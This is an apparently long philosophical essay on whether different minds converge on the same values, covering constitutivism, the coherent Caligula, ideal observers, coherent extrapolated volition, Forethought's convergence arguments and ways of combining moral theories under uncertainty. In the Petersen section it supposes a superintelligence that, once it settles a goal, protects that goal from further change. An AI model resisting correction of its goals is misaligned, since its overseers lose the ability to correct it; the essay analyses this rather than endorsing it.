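The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out a further argument by Korsgaard that is meant to cover this case. She argues that things have value because rational agents choose them as ends, so anyone who values anything must value the capacity for rational choice. Since others have this capacity too, the Mafioso must value it in the shopkeeper as well as in himself. Critics reply that a condition of something's value need not itself be valuable. For example, medicine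 is valuable because people get ill, but that doesn't make illness good.

If Korsgaard were right, every agent would test its principles the same way, but they would not all share a ranking of outcomes. She distinguishes principles that every rational being could act on, which are permissible, from those that every rational being must act on. Agents with very different projects could all stay within these limits.

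Even if agency has norms, someone might not care about being an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks whatever feature gives agency its norms. It readily admits that its movements don't count as actions and asks why it should want them to. Enoch compares agency to chess. A chess player has to aim for checkmate, and some moves are correct given that aim. But in an example from Silverstein (2015), *The Shmagency Question*, the building is about to collapse, and the player should leave even if there is a good move to make. The rules of chess matter only to someone who has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone who has a reason to be an agent, and that this reason would have to come from something other than agency itself.

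The main reply is that nobody can stand outside agency as people can stand outside chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that people can decide whether to go on playing chess without making a move in the game, but deciding whether to go on being an agent is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent that demands a reason is therefore already weighing reasons, which undermines its claim to be indifferent. People can stop being agents by falling asleep or dying, but they are still agents while they deliberate about whether to do so.

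Silverstein thinks that talk of inescapability confuses the matter. He points out that he can leave his office only by doing something in it, yet the office is still easy to leave. He would base the reply on the connection between agency and reasons, namely that asking what reasons one has makes sense only from an agent's point of view. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

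These replies seem to weaken Enoch's objection, since someone who asks for reasons can't coherently dismiss all of them. But they work best for a minimal kind of agency, which involves little more than weighing reasons and acting on them. A paperclip maximiser does both when it chooses which of two mines to use. Korsgaard can derive morality only if agency includes valuing rational agents for their own sake, and it is easy to imagine a capable planner that doesn't. Ferrero argues only that agency is inescapable and leaves open whether substantive norms follow.

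### The coherent Caligula

Sharon Street uses the notoriously cruel Roman emperor Caligula to argue that no such derivation will succeed. Her Caligula is ideally coherent, meaning that he reasons without error and his values fit together, and he values torturing people for fun. In an earlier reply to Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard had used a coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

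Street's own view is that Caligula has made no mistake. As Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, his judgement that he has reason to torture people survives scrutiny in the light of his other judgements about reasons, and on her constructivism that is enough to give him conclusive reasons to do it. Street thinks that human beings have similar reasons only because they have similar natures and circumstances. (Michael Smith, by contrast, holds that talk of reasons presupposes that fully rational agents would converge in what they want.)

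The other philosophers have to find a fault in Caligula. Gewirth must say that Caligula contradicts himself, because he claims a right to freedom and well-being as an agent but denies it to his prisoners, who are also agents. But an emperor who relies on his guards for protection may never have claimed a right against anyone.

Hare must say either that Caligula isn't making a moral judgement or that he doesn't fully know what his prisoners' suffering is like. Full knowledge would give him an aversion to being tortured in their place, which would normally outweigh his amusement. But if Caligula wanted to torture people strongly enough, his desire would outweigh the aversion, and Hare's theory would favour the torture. Hare accepted this consequence for the similar case of a fanatic, though he thought people with such extreme preferences were very unlikely to exist.

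Korsgaard must say that Caligula is defective as an agent. One of her answers is that agency comes in degrees and that bad actions are poor at unifying the person who performs them. Pauer-Studer objects that people often plan evil acts carefully and seem perfectly unified when they carry them out. Korsgaard's other answer, which draws on Plato, is that a bad person is governed by the wrong law, such as one of honour or obsession. But if being autonomous just means following the categorical imperative, an autonomous agent can't choose a different law. Pauer-Studer concludes that the categorical imperative is constitutive of morality as a social practice, not of agency as such. On this view Caligula need not be defective as an agent, but the argument no longer shows that morality binds agents who take no part in the practice.

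The example doesn't refute these arguments on its own, because calling Caligula coherent assumes that they fail. But their defenders do have to show where he contradicts himself, and every contradiction they have offered depends on a premise he can reject.

Street thinks that nothing normative follows from every standpoint, except that every agent has conclusive reason to accept constructivism itself. She argues that evolution shaped our values, and that it would be an unlikely coincidence if it had led us to moral facts that exist independently of us. Guardo replies that this argument relies on ordinary standards of evidence, such as preferring simpler scientific explanations. Street is also a constructivist about reasons for belief, so she must allow that a sufficiently odd thinker could have no reason to accept those standards. If Guardo is right, not every agent has conclusive reason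 to accept constructivism.

### Goals that a mind must work out for itself

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that an artificial superintelligence, unlike Caligula, usually would not know exactly what its goals are, and that working them out would tend to make it ethical. For example, the instruction "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold a sheet of paper. It also doesn't settle whether an ordinary paperclip still counts once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might use it, into more paperclips. Designers can't write down every answer in advance, so the machine has to learn the rest.

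An argument from Hume seems to show that a machine cannot reason its way to a new final goal. If it revises its final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, and that standard was its real final goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, or how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence rules out some goals, such as one that both requires and forbids clips under 20 nanometres, but it is too formal to be a goal itself.

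Petersen thinks coherence must also extend over time. Street describes a woman called Hortense who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She looks more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference. To avoid this, an agent's goals must fit with those of its future selves. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so no sharp line separates a machine's future selves from its descendants, and the machine should want its goals to fit with those of both.

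Petersen then extends the same reasoning back to the machine's designers. The machine directs its successors towards its own goals, just as its designers directed it towards theirs, so working out the designers' goals is part of working out its own. The designers presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Their goals are in turn connected to other people's, so the machine ends up looking for coherence among everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

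The backward step is the least convincing. A machine has a reason to give its successors its own goals, because otherwise they may work against it, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, yet people who learn this don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible. Petersen could reply that people already have other goals, while the machine is still looking for its own and may have no better evidence than its designers' intentions. But the machine could instead fill the gaps in its instruction with whatever definition made paperclips easiest to produce, and its goals would be just as coherent.

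Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to a machine with a simple and precise goal. Designers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to exact tolerances, leaving nothing for coherence to fill in. Petersen suspects that such a simple goal might not support real intelligence, but he doesn't rely on this. If he is wrong, the orthogonality thesis holds for exactly the machines that people worry about. A vague goal may also not stay vague for long. Once a machine has settled on a definition, even a bad one, it has the usual reason to protect its goal from further change.

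If the argument did work, the machine would pursue some combination of everyone's goals. Coherence alone doesn't determine how much weight each person's goals should get, so many different functions would qualify. The result might also not be universal, because two machines built by civilisations that had never met would start from different predecessors. Each could treat its makers well even if the two machines pursued quite different goals.

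## Whether reflection brings different agents together

Agents can reason without error and still want different things, as the coherent Caligula seems to. But they might come to want the same things if they had all the facts and unlimited time to think, which philosophers call idealised reflection. Several theories define what is good, or what people have reason to do, as whatever someone would favour after such reflection. These theories give a single account of the good only if everyone would end up favouring the same things.

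### Ideal observers and better-informed selves

The American philosopher Roderick Firth published the best-known version of the ideal observer theory in 1952. It holds that an act is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines how the act would affect each person, has no personal stake and no favourites, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Suppose a town wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. An ideal observer would know how much water the town needs, imagine what it would be like to run short of water or to lose a farm, and give no extra weight to a farm that belonged to a cousin.

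Richard Brandt soon objected that two observers could have all these qualities and still react differently. One might think that cheaper water for ten thousand households outweighs the loss of six family farms, and the other might disagree, although neither has overlooked anything. Under Firth's definition, an act is right only if every ideal observer would approve of it, so if they disagree about the reservoir, building it is neither right nor wrong.

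Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), replaces the observer with an adviser. On his account, Leila has reason to do whatever a fully rational version of herself, looking at her situation, would want her to do. If she wants to eat a poisonous mushroom because she mistakes it for a chanterelle, her fully rational self knows that it is poisonous and wants her to leave it alone. For Smith, being fully rational also involves revising one's desires so that they form a coherent set that one can justify.

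Smith thinks that claims about reasons are true only if all fully rational agents would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. The unsigned draft *Should we expect moral convergence?* quotes him as having some confidence in "a convergence in our desires under conditions of full rationality". A person's tastes can count among the circumstances, so two people can agree that wine lovers should go to the wine bar and beer lovers to the pub. This makes convergence more plausible, but if everything an agent wants counted as a circumstance, agents could converge and still be in conflict. For example, the staple society might agree that whoever loves paperclips should make paperclips, but still refuse to give paperclip lovers the wire.

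According to the same draft, David Sobel denies that fully rational agents are likely to converge, but still ties each person's reasons to what an idealised version of that person would want. Leila's reasons can then differ from Caligula's even after both have thought everything through. If reasons required convergence, as Smith holds, and agents would not converge, as Sobel expects, nobody would have any reasons. It seems easier to accept Sobel's view that reasons differ from one agent to another.

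Yudkowsky applied the same idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on those wishes only where they cohere. Yudkowsky would require more agreement before the AI steered towards a narrow range of futures. The AI would deflect an asteroid if nearly everyone wished to survive the strike, but it wouldn't build a particular utopia that only a bare majority wanted. The proposal therefore doesn't fail if people still disagree after reflection, but the more they disagree, the less the AI does for them. If some people would stay selfish however long they thought, the wishes that cohere might cover little more than basic protection for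 everyone.

Whether extrapolated wishes would cohere is partly an empirical question, and people can investigate it without settling whether there are moral facts. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist follower of Kant could both predict that all humans would arrive at the same ideals, and disagree only about whether those ideals were true.

### The convergent morality thesis

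In *Moral ~realism* (2024), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defends the convergent morality thesis, which is that some "non-tiny" fraction of possible minds, including ours, would want approximately the same things after reflection. Cotton-Barratt's credence in the thesis is about 75%, up from 60% in a draft two years earlier, and could easily change again. If the thesis is true, the good has a short description, perhaps something like "what evolved social beings want after careful moral reflection", although working out what they want might take an enormous amount of computation.

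Cotton-Barratt's main evidence is that humans seem to make moral progress by thinking. People often reach new views through arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. Cotton-Barratt is also inclined to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought long and hard about a question, especially if they already know all the considerations on Cotton-Barratt's own side. If someone were about to gain control of the universe, Cotton-Barratt would care less about their present moral views than about whether they would seriously try to find out what is right and then do it. These intuitions are stronger for ethics than for art but less secure than for mathematics, and they weaken somewhat for people from distant cultures.

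Reflection seems to bring at least some minds closer together. If it doesn't do the same for aliens, Cotton-Barratt sees two possible explanations. Reflection might stop having this effect somewhere between human and alien minds, which Cotton-Barratt finds fairly implausible. Or reasoning might establish only part of morality, such as the rule against theft that the paperclip and staple societies share. Human morality may have begun similarly, as rules that helped societies feed more people and win wars. But Cotton-Barratt thinks people who reflect on morality now have moved beyond that purpose, since hardly anyone thinks the purpose of honesty is to increase the population.

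On that assumption, Cotton-Barratt tentatively gives 40% to humans ending up with significantly different values from one another, 15% to many humans converging on something peculiar to humans, and 45% to a wider convergence that includes some aliens. Convergence among humans alone gets the lowest figure because it is the most complicated hypothesis. It requires human minds to be similar enough for reflection to lead them to the same values, but too different from all other minds for those to converge with them. The 15% looks too low. Humans share an ancestry and a body plan that no alien shares, so if the values an agent reaches through reflection depend on its starting point, convergence among humans alone is roughly what we should expect.

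The 45% is also well below the 75%, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't explain how the two fit together. A grand bargain like the one Dai describes, which the same post also discusses, may account for part of the gap. To account for all of it, the bargain would have to succeed in 30 of the remaining 55 cases out of 100, slightly more than half. One commenter objects that this is compromise, not convergence. Cotton-Barratt answers that compromise and convergence may not be cleanly separate, since agents who know about the bargain might consider it when they reflect on their own values. That is speculative, and without that assumption a fair estimate for convergence alone is closer to 45%.

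Another commenter accepts that humans share some moral assumptions and methods, but doubts that they share enough to converge. People may also agree only because they conform to those around them, the commenter adds, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. A more sympathetic commenter points to evolution, which produced camera-like eyes separately in vertebrates and octopuses. But those eyes are alike because light behaves the same way everywhere. Living in groups may likewise lead very different species to value keeping promises, without giving them a reason to agree on what to do with the galaxy.

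Gloor also expects some convergence, but thinks people often overstate it. Cotton-Barratt suggests we might build AI systems that pursue the good as they come to understand it. Gloor thinks the practical question is whether there would be enough convergence to justify building these instead of systems that do what humans want.

When making decisions, Cotton-Barratt would heavily discount the possibility that humans don't converge on reflection. If they don't, even Cotton-Barratt might reach very different values by reflecting tomorrow rather than today, so it would matter less whose values won. A reply, apparently by Dai, disputes that it would matter less. According to the reply, people's reflective views probably still depend on their culture and starting point, and may be partly selfish, so a person's own later views would usually suit them better than a stranger's. People who never converge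 could also get much of what they want by trading, or by winning. Cotton-Barratt concedes part of this, and admits to not really believing in a world without convergence and so not having thought much about what it would be like.

### Present agreement and past progress

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought set a more demanding test in *Convergence and Compromise*, which they call widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to bring it about. The motivation has to be a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who campaigns for national parks for this reason would stop if they learned that it wasn't the best thing they could do, while someone who just loves national parks would carry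 on.

If this kind of convergence were likely, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of turning out well, because the dictator would eventually discover what is good and want to promote it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed something like this. They think such convergence is unlikely. They also assume, from their companion essay *No Easy Eutopia*, that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the possible value, so rough agreement would not be enough.

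People already agree about a lot, but much of this agreement is about means, such as health. With enough technology, people who value pleasure might turn lives into uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left, which people who value satisfied preferences would see as a loss.

Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop. In 1890 its president, Wilford Woodruff, received a revelation forbidding new plural marriages, and today most Mormons disapprove of polygamy. Forethought also mentions countries that gave up the slave trade under pressure from Britain. In both cases people changed their behaviour because of someone else's power, and their beliefs could change later without anyone discovering anything by reflection.

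People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after 10 metres, whatever directions they choose, but perhaps not after 100 miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model has two dimensions, a choice that Moorhouse admits was arbitrary when a reader questions it in the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

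A more serious limitation of the walking analogy is that the walkers move independently. This assumes that nothing pulls them together, which is the point in dispute. If two walkers start together on a line and each take random steps one unit long, they are typically about 4.5 units apart after 10 steps and about 141 units apart after 10,000. If a weak force also moves each of them 1% of the way towards a common point before every step, the typical gap is 4.3 units after 10 steps but only 10 units after 10,000. Agreement after so little reflection is therefore almost no help in determining whether such a force exists, so it is equally weak evidence for and against later agreement.

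Reflection could sometimes bring agents with different values together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers what happens when people have to reformulate their moral values in new concepts. Small details in how they do this might leave very similar values far apart. But very different values might also end up close together if they turn out to concern different aspects of one thing, much as the morning star and the evening star turned out to be the same planet.

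Past moral progress looks like better evidence, because it has a direction. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have changed greatly, and even dictatorships now usually pretend to be democratic. Smith cites this growing agreement as evidence for moral realism. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* grants that people probably agree more about morality than they used to, but argues that views can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with rational debate. To support realism, Smith would need a history of how people changed their minds.

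Forethought offers three possible explanations for the spread of liberal values that give no reason to expect further progress. These values may have spread because of who happened to gain power, and we might now hold more authoritarian values if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may do better in industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may have adopted similar values because this made trade easier and war less likely. Modern people are also bound to be impressed by a trend that leads to their own values. To illustrate this, Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Douglas Hofstadter's description of friends spread along a beach at sunset, who each see the glittering line on the water pointing straight at them.

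The record is also less impressive on some moral views. Farmers now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. A total utilitarian could also count it as a loss that American women stopped having at least four children each, since the United States would otherwise have more than a billion people living in an affluent democracy. Whether history has been moving towards the good therefore depends partly on which moral view we use to judge it, but history was supposed to help us agree on one.

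Even real moral progress might remain incomplete, because much of it came from groups that spoke up for themselves, and not every group will. Chickens and digital minds designed never to complain about servitude would not campaign for better treatment, and people who will never exist can't object to their nonexistence. *Should we expect moral convergence?* also raises the possibility that civilisations might all converge on whatever values make a civilisation powerful. These shared values would motivate them but would not be accurate.

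### More thinking and more money

Very capable AI advisers could let people reflect far more than anyone has so far. Forethought expects that each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. This should remove disagreements that come from factual mistakes or plain errors of reasoning.

But people may not want to follow the results of reflection. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would give the money to strangers instead. You would probably still buy the present. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most people would find their ideally reflective selves undesirably alien, or would pick advisers who already shared their outlook, as politicians do now. The advisers also couldn't always explain the arguments in time, just as we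 couldn't easily explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

Wealth might make people more altruistic without changing their values. Suppose that Rosa gets 100 × ln(x) units of utility from spending x thousand dollars a year on herself, and 1 unit from each thousand she gives away. An extra thousand spent on herself adds about 100/x units, which is more than 1 until she is spending $100,000, so she keeps the first $100,000 and gives away the rest. With this weak concern for others, she gives nothing on an income of $80,000 a year, 90% on $1 million, and 99.99% on $1 billion.

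The argument depends on Rosa's selfish desires running out. If she also gets 2 units from every thousand she spends on a private collection of galaxies, she gives nothing at any income. Forethought estimates that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is somewhat discouraging, although their giving is a much higher share of what they actually spend, perhaps 20–50%. Even if Rosa gives nearly everything away, she may give it to a misguided cause.

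In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse, OscarD is more hopeful about prosperity. Richer and happier people may have more time and energy for ethics, and ending the worst abuse of children would probably produce fewer cruel adults. OscarD also suggests that a minority who actively look for the good could gradually influence everyone else. This fits the walking model quite well. If everyone drifts 0.1 units in the same direction at every step, drift and random movement are about equal after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the drift is 1,000 units and the random movement only about 100. Moorhouse replies that this works only if better moral views are on average more persuasive, and catchy but false ideas might spread faster. OscarD answers that the minority would still have an influence unless the truth were less catchy than falsehood. That seems right, but the people looking for the good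 also have to influence others in the same direction.

### A dilemma about moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against widespread, accurate and motivational convergence is a dilemma. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone wants, people may well come to believe the same things, but the truth will probably strike most of them as strange. If motivational internalists are right, people may prefer not to learn it, just as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If externalists are right, people may learn it without changing how they act.

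If there are no objective moral facts, motivation is easier to achieve but agreement is harder. On the simplest subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then require everyone else to come to share your current preferences, including your preference that you in particular should not starve. A subtler subjectivist identifies the good with what people would prefer after idealised reflection. This could produce agreement if there were one correct way to idealise, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think a subjectivist can't consistently claim there is one. Someone who doubts that any values are objectively correct should also doubt that any method for choosing them is. So each person has to reflect in whatever way they prefer, and different methods may lead to different values.

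The realist half of the dilemma is the weaker one. Even if the moral truth would seem strange to us now, it might not seem strange to people who had understood the arguments for it. *Should we expect moral convergence?* acknowledges that moral truth might attract rational agents as strongly as mathematical truth does. It also describes a view on which anyone who has certain experiences can tell that they are good, and will then want there to be more of them. On that view, morally motivated people who tried enough different experiences would eventually agree. But the draft calls this view almost certainly wrong, and adds that unadventurous people could still miss the best experiences. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that realism makes their kind of convergence more likely, so they don't need the realist half of the dilemma to be decisive.

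### Two utilitarians who disagree

The anti-realist half relies on what Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters, which are questions that a moral theory leaves open and that people can answer in many ways without making a mistake. Suppose Ines and Karl reflect for centuries, agree on all the non-moral facts, and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. They might still want very different futures, because they have not yet settled what pleasure is and which experiences contain the most of it.

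Suppose one unit of energy can run a simulated mind through either 1,000 hours of calm contentment or 100 hours of the thrill of discovery. Ines thinks an hour of discovery is worth 50 hours of contentment, while Karl thinks it is worth 2. If we count an hour of contentment as 1, a unit of energy spent on contentment is worth 1,000 to both of them. Spent on discovery, it is worth 100 × 50 = 5,000 to Ines but only 100 × 2 = 200 to Karl, so Ines would fill the universe with discovery and Karl would fill it with contentment. By either one's standards, the other's universe achieves only a fifth of the possible value.

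No measurement would obviously settle their dispute. Forethought cites Derek Parfit's remark that the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, listening to music, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If pleasure is not one kind of thing, we won't learn from facts about brains how much one kind of pleasure is worth relative to another. As long as Ines and Karl can affect only ordinary human lives, they will support the same hospitals and may never notice that they disagree.

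They could instead agree to measure pleasure by how strongly a mind is drawn to an experience, which is a fact about how the mind works. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people value some experiences that don't attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, and others that would be unpleasant in a different setting, such as sad films. Ines could therefore reject the measure without contradicting herself. But if both accepted it, how to measure pleasure would no longer be a free parameter, so the example is most persuasive when applied to people still undecided about what pleasure is.

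Other moral views have even more parameters. People have to decide which theory of well-being is right, whether anything besides well-being matters, how to trade one good against another, and whether a good becomes less valuable as there is more of it, and if so by what formula. The method of reflection also has parameters, such as how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far people are willing to move from their present views. Ines, for example, might refuse to follow any argument that would lead her to care less about her children.

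Some commenters on the argument expect that, after reflection, they would also want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. If everyone came to want this, their aims would overlap even though their other tastes differed. Forethought compares this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty of staying best friends with a classmate forever, because both the person reflecting and the people they now care about may change almost beyond recognition. The comparison is a little unfair, since caring about other people's wishes doesn't require those people to stay the same. But the concern still has to survive the person's own reflection, and people would have to agree on whose wishes count.

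### The premises behind the disagreement

Cotton-Barratt agrees with Moorhouse and MacAskill more than their conclusions suggest. All three think that convergence among humans alone is less likely than either no convergence or a broad convergence that includes aliens. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that minds will converge on a narrow target only if something in the world leads them to it. They think shared human preferences are too vague to do this, and that if something else does, it should affect aliens as well.

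They also agree that people should act mainly as if broad convergence were true. In Forethought's example, you have a billionth of all power and nobody else's reflective values match yours. The future might achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if you controlled everything, and making yourself a hundred times more powerful would raise this to a millionth. If minds do converge broadly, the future might instead reach 10% of its potential on average, provided humanity survives. Increasing the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then add just as much, since 10% of 1/100,000 is a millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think someone who devoted their life to the problem could increase the chance by more. However, the comparison treats value as equally important in both cases. An anti-realist who cares about their own reflective values may not see why the less likely case should take priority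 merely because it is easier to improve.

The authors differ more over how close agreement has to be. Cotton-Barratt requires only that values approximately coincide, and Ines and Karl might well pass that test, since both want a universe full of happy minds. They fail Forethought's test because each would lose most of the value they care about in the other's universe. Anyone who doubts that the best futures are such a narrow target should worry less about free parameters. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader accepts that the target is narrow but asks why anyone should aim for it when Moorhouse and MacAskill expect to miss. The reader would rather improve society's ability to keep moving towards better conditions. This needs much less convergence, because people who disagree about the ideal can often agree that some change is an improvement.

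In the same thread, Moorhouse allows that someone could coherently stay optimistic. They might want whatever is ultimately valuable and trust that it will be discovered, or expect the future to come close enough to what they would want after reflecting. Moorhouse thinks these views are weaker than they look, though not hopeless. These views assume that people will actually reflect and act on the results, whereas Cotton-Barratt's thesis is only about what minds would want if they reflected, so it could be true of every human even if almost nobody did.

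## Combining moral theories when none is certain

Agents who never agree on one moral theory might still act alike if they all stayed unsure which theory is true. Suppose every careful reasoner thought that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and a few other views each had some chance of being correct. If they all weighed these views in the same way, they would share a moral function, even if none of them fully believed any of the theories behind it.

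The most popular rule for doing this is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, an agent multiplies the choiceworthiness the option has on each theory by the agent's credence in that theory (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1), and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Suppose a town can either drain a wetland to build a large hospital or build a smaller clinic elsewhere. On theory T1 only human welfare matters, and the hospital scores 10 and the clinic 6. On theory T2 only unspoilt nature matters, and the hospital scores 0 and the clinic 9. Omar, a councillor, has a credence of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. For him the hospital is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the clinic 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so he should vote for the clinic. His colleague Lena has credences of 0.9 and 0.1. For her the hospital is worth 9 and the clinic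 6.3, so she should vote for the hospital. They use the same rule, theories and scores but vote differently because the hospital is worth more than the clinic only when credence in T1 is above 9/13, or about 0.69.

As with the paperclips and staples, the result depends on arbitrary units. If we divide every T2 score by ten, the clinic is worth only 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 3.96 to Omar, and he should switch to the hospital. So two agents who use this rule are sure to share a function only if they have the same credences and the same exchange rate between the theories.

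### Following the most probable theory

An agent can avoid an exchange rate by following the theory it finds most probable. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show that what this favourite-theory rule recommends depends on how we count theories. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a theory that forbids killing should kill one person to save ten. If they then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and give each 30%, the theory that forbids killing becomes their favourite and they should let the ten die, even though their moral outlook hasn't really changed.

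The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two versions count as one theory if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. But even a small difference between versions can matter in some choice. Suppose Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ only in how much more. On this way of counting, Tracy has to follow utilitarianism, even when doing so is wrong according to all 98 versions of prioritarianism.

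Tracy could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This avoids the counting problem but, like the favourite-theory rule, ignores how much is at stake. As a result, two people with credences of 51% and 49% in the same theory could act in opposite ways even when one of the mistakes would be terrible. Under expected choiceworthiness, agents with nearly equal credences also sometimes choose differently, but only when both options have nearly the same expected score, so neither agent thinks the other is making a serious mistake.

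MacAskill and colleagues defend expected choiceworthiness mainly by analogy with uncertainty about facts. On this view, we can assign probabilities to moral theories even though a fundamental moral truth presumably could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* objects that the analogy fails at a step the rule depends on, which is comparing stakes across theories. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but it's unclear what would measure a broken promise on one theory against lost happiness on another.

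### Putting theories on one scale

The exchange rate between some pairs of theories seems obvious. If two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count, it is natural to assume that saving a human life is worth the same on both.

This method fails for some other pairs of theories. Utilitarians and prioritarians agree that saving two similar people is twice as good as saving one, so we might use the value of saving one life as the common unit. Suppose a drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years, and that prioritarians value a life at the square root of its length. The benefit is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 for the prioritarian. Setting these equal makes one prioritarian unit worth nine utilitarian ones. If the patient is 64, the utilitarian benefit is still 9 but the prioritarian benefit is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit is now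 worth about 17 utilitarian ones, which is inconsistent with the first rate.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This gives too much weight to theories that sort acts into just two groups. For example, someone might be 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which value runs from 10 billion people in agony to 10 billion lives saved, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and nearly everything else is fine. Suppose this person could save their family by lying to a murderer at the door. Saving a family covers a tiny fraction of the utilitarian range, while lying covers the whole range of the other theory, so under Lockhart's rule they should not lie. This would be true even if their credence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

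MacAskill and colleagues instead give every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. To do this, we subtract the mean from each of a theory's scores and divide by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Teachers do the same when they compare marks from a hard exam and an easy one. The table adds building nothing as a third option for the council.

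| Option | T1 | T2 | T1, rescaled | T2, rescaled | Expected score for Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 0 | 1.14 | −1.41 | 0.12 |
| Clinic | 6 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | −1.30 | 0.82 | −0.45 |

Omar should vote for the clinic, and dividing every T2 score by ten would no longer change this, because their standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

We use variance because theories that we can't compare should have equal influence for equal credence. A theory on which every option is equally good has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. If we plot the scores as a point in space, with one axis per option, the distance to the nearest uniform theory depends only on their standard deviation. MacAskill and colleagues reach the same answer from an idea in voting theory, on which theories have equal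 influence if a small increase in credence in any one of them improves the expected result by the same amount, judged by that theory's own standards.

Under this method, two agents with identical credences could still rank the hospital and the clinic differently if one of them had an extra option. If the council drops the third option, which Omar was never going to choose, each theory's two scores become 1 and −1. The hospital then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the clinic −0.2, so Omar should switch to the hospital. With only two options, the method always favours the more probable theory.

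We could avoid this by calculating the variance over all conceivable options instead of only the available ones. But nobody knows how the hospital compares with everything anyone could conceivably do, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the available options. Either way, someone has to decide how much weight each option gets. Otherwise, counting the hospital as two options because it could be painted in two colours would change the result. A universal function would require all agents to use the same weights.

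MacAskill and colleagues use variance to compare theories only where there is no true comparison between them. They don't think it shows how theories really compare. If it did, a utilitarian who counts animals would have to value a human life less than one who doesn't, because including animals increases the spread of the scores. In other cases, they think there may be a scale of choiceworthiness independent of any one theory, just as we can ask whether one physical theory assigns more mass to an object than another does. Such a scale would give every agent the same exchange rate between theories, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks there are no moral facts for it to measure.

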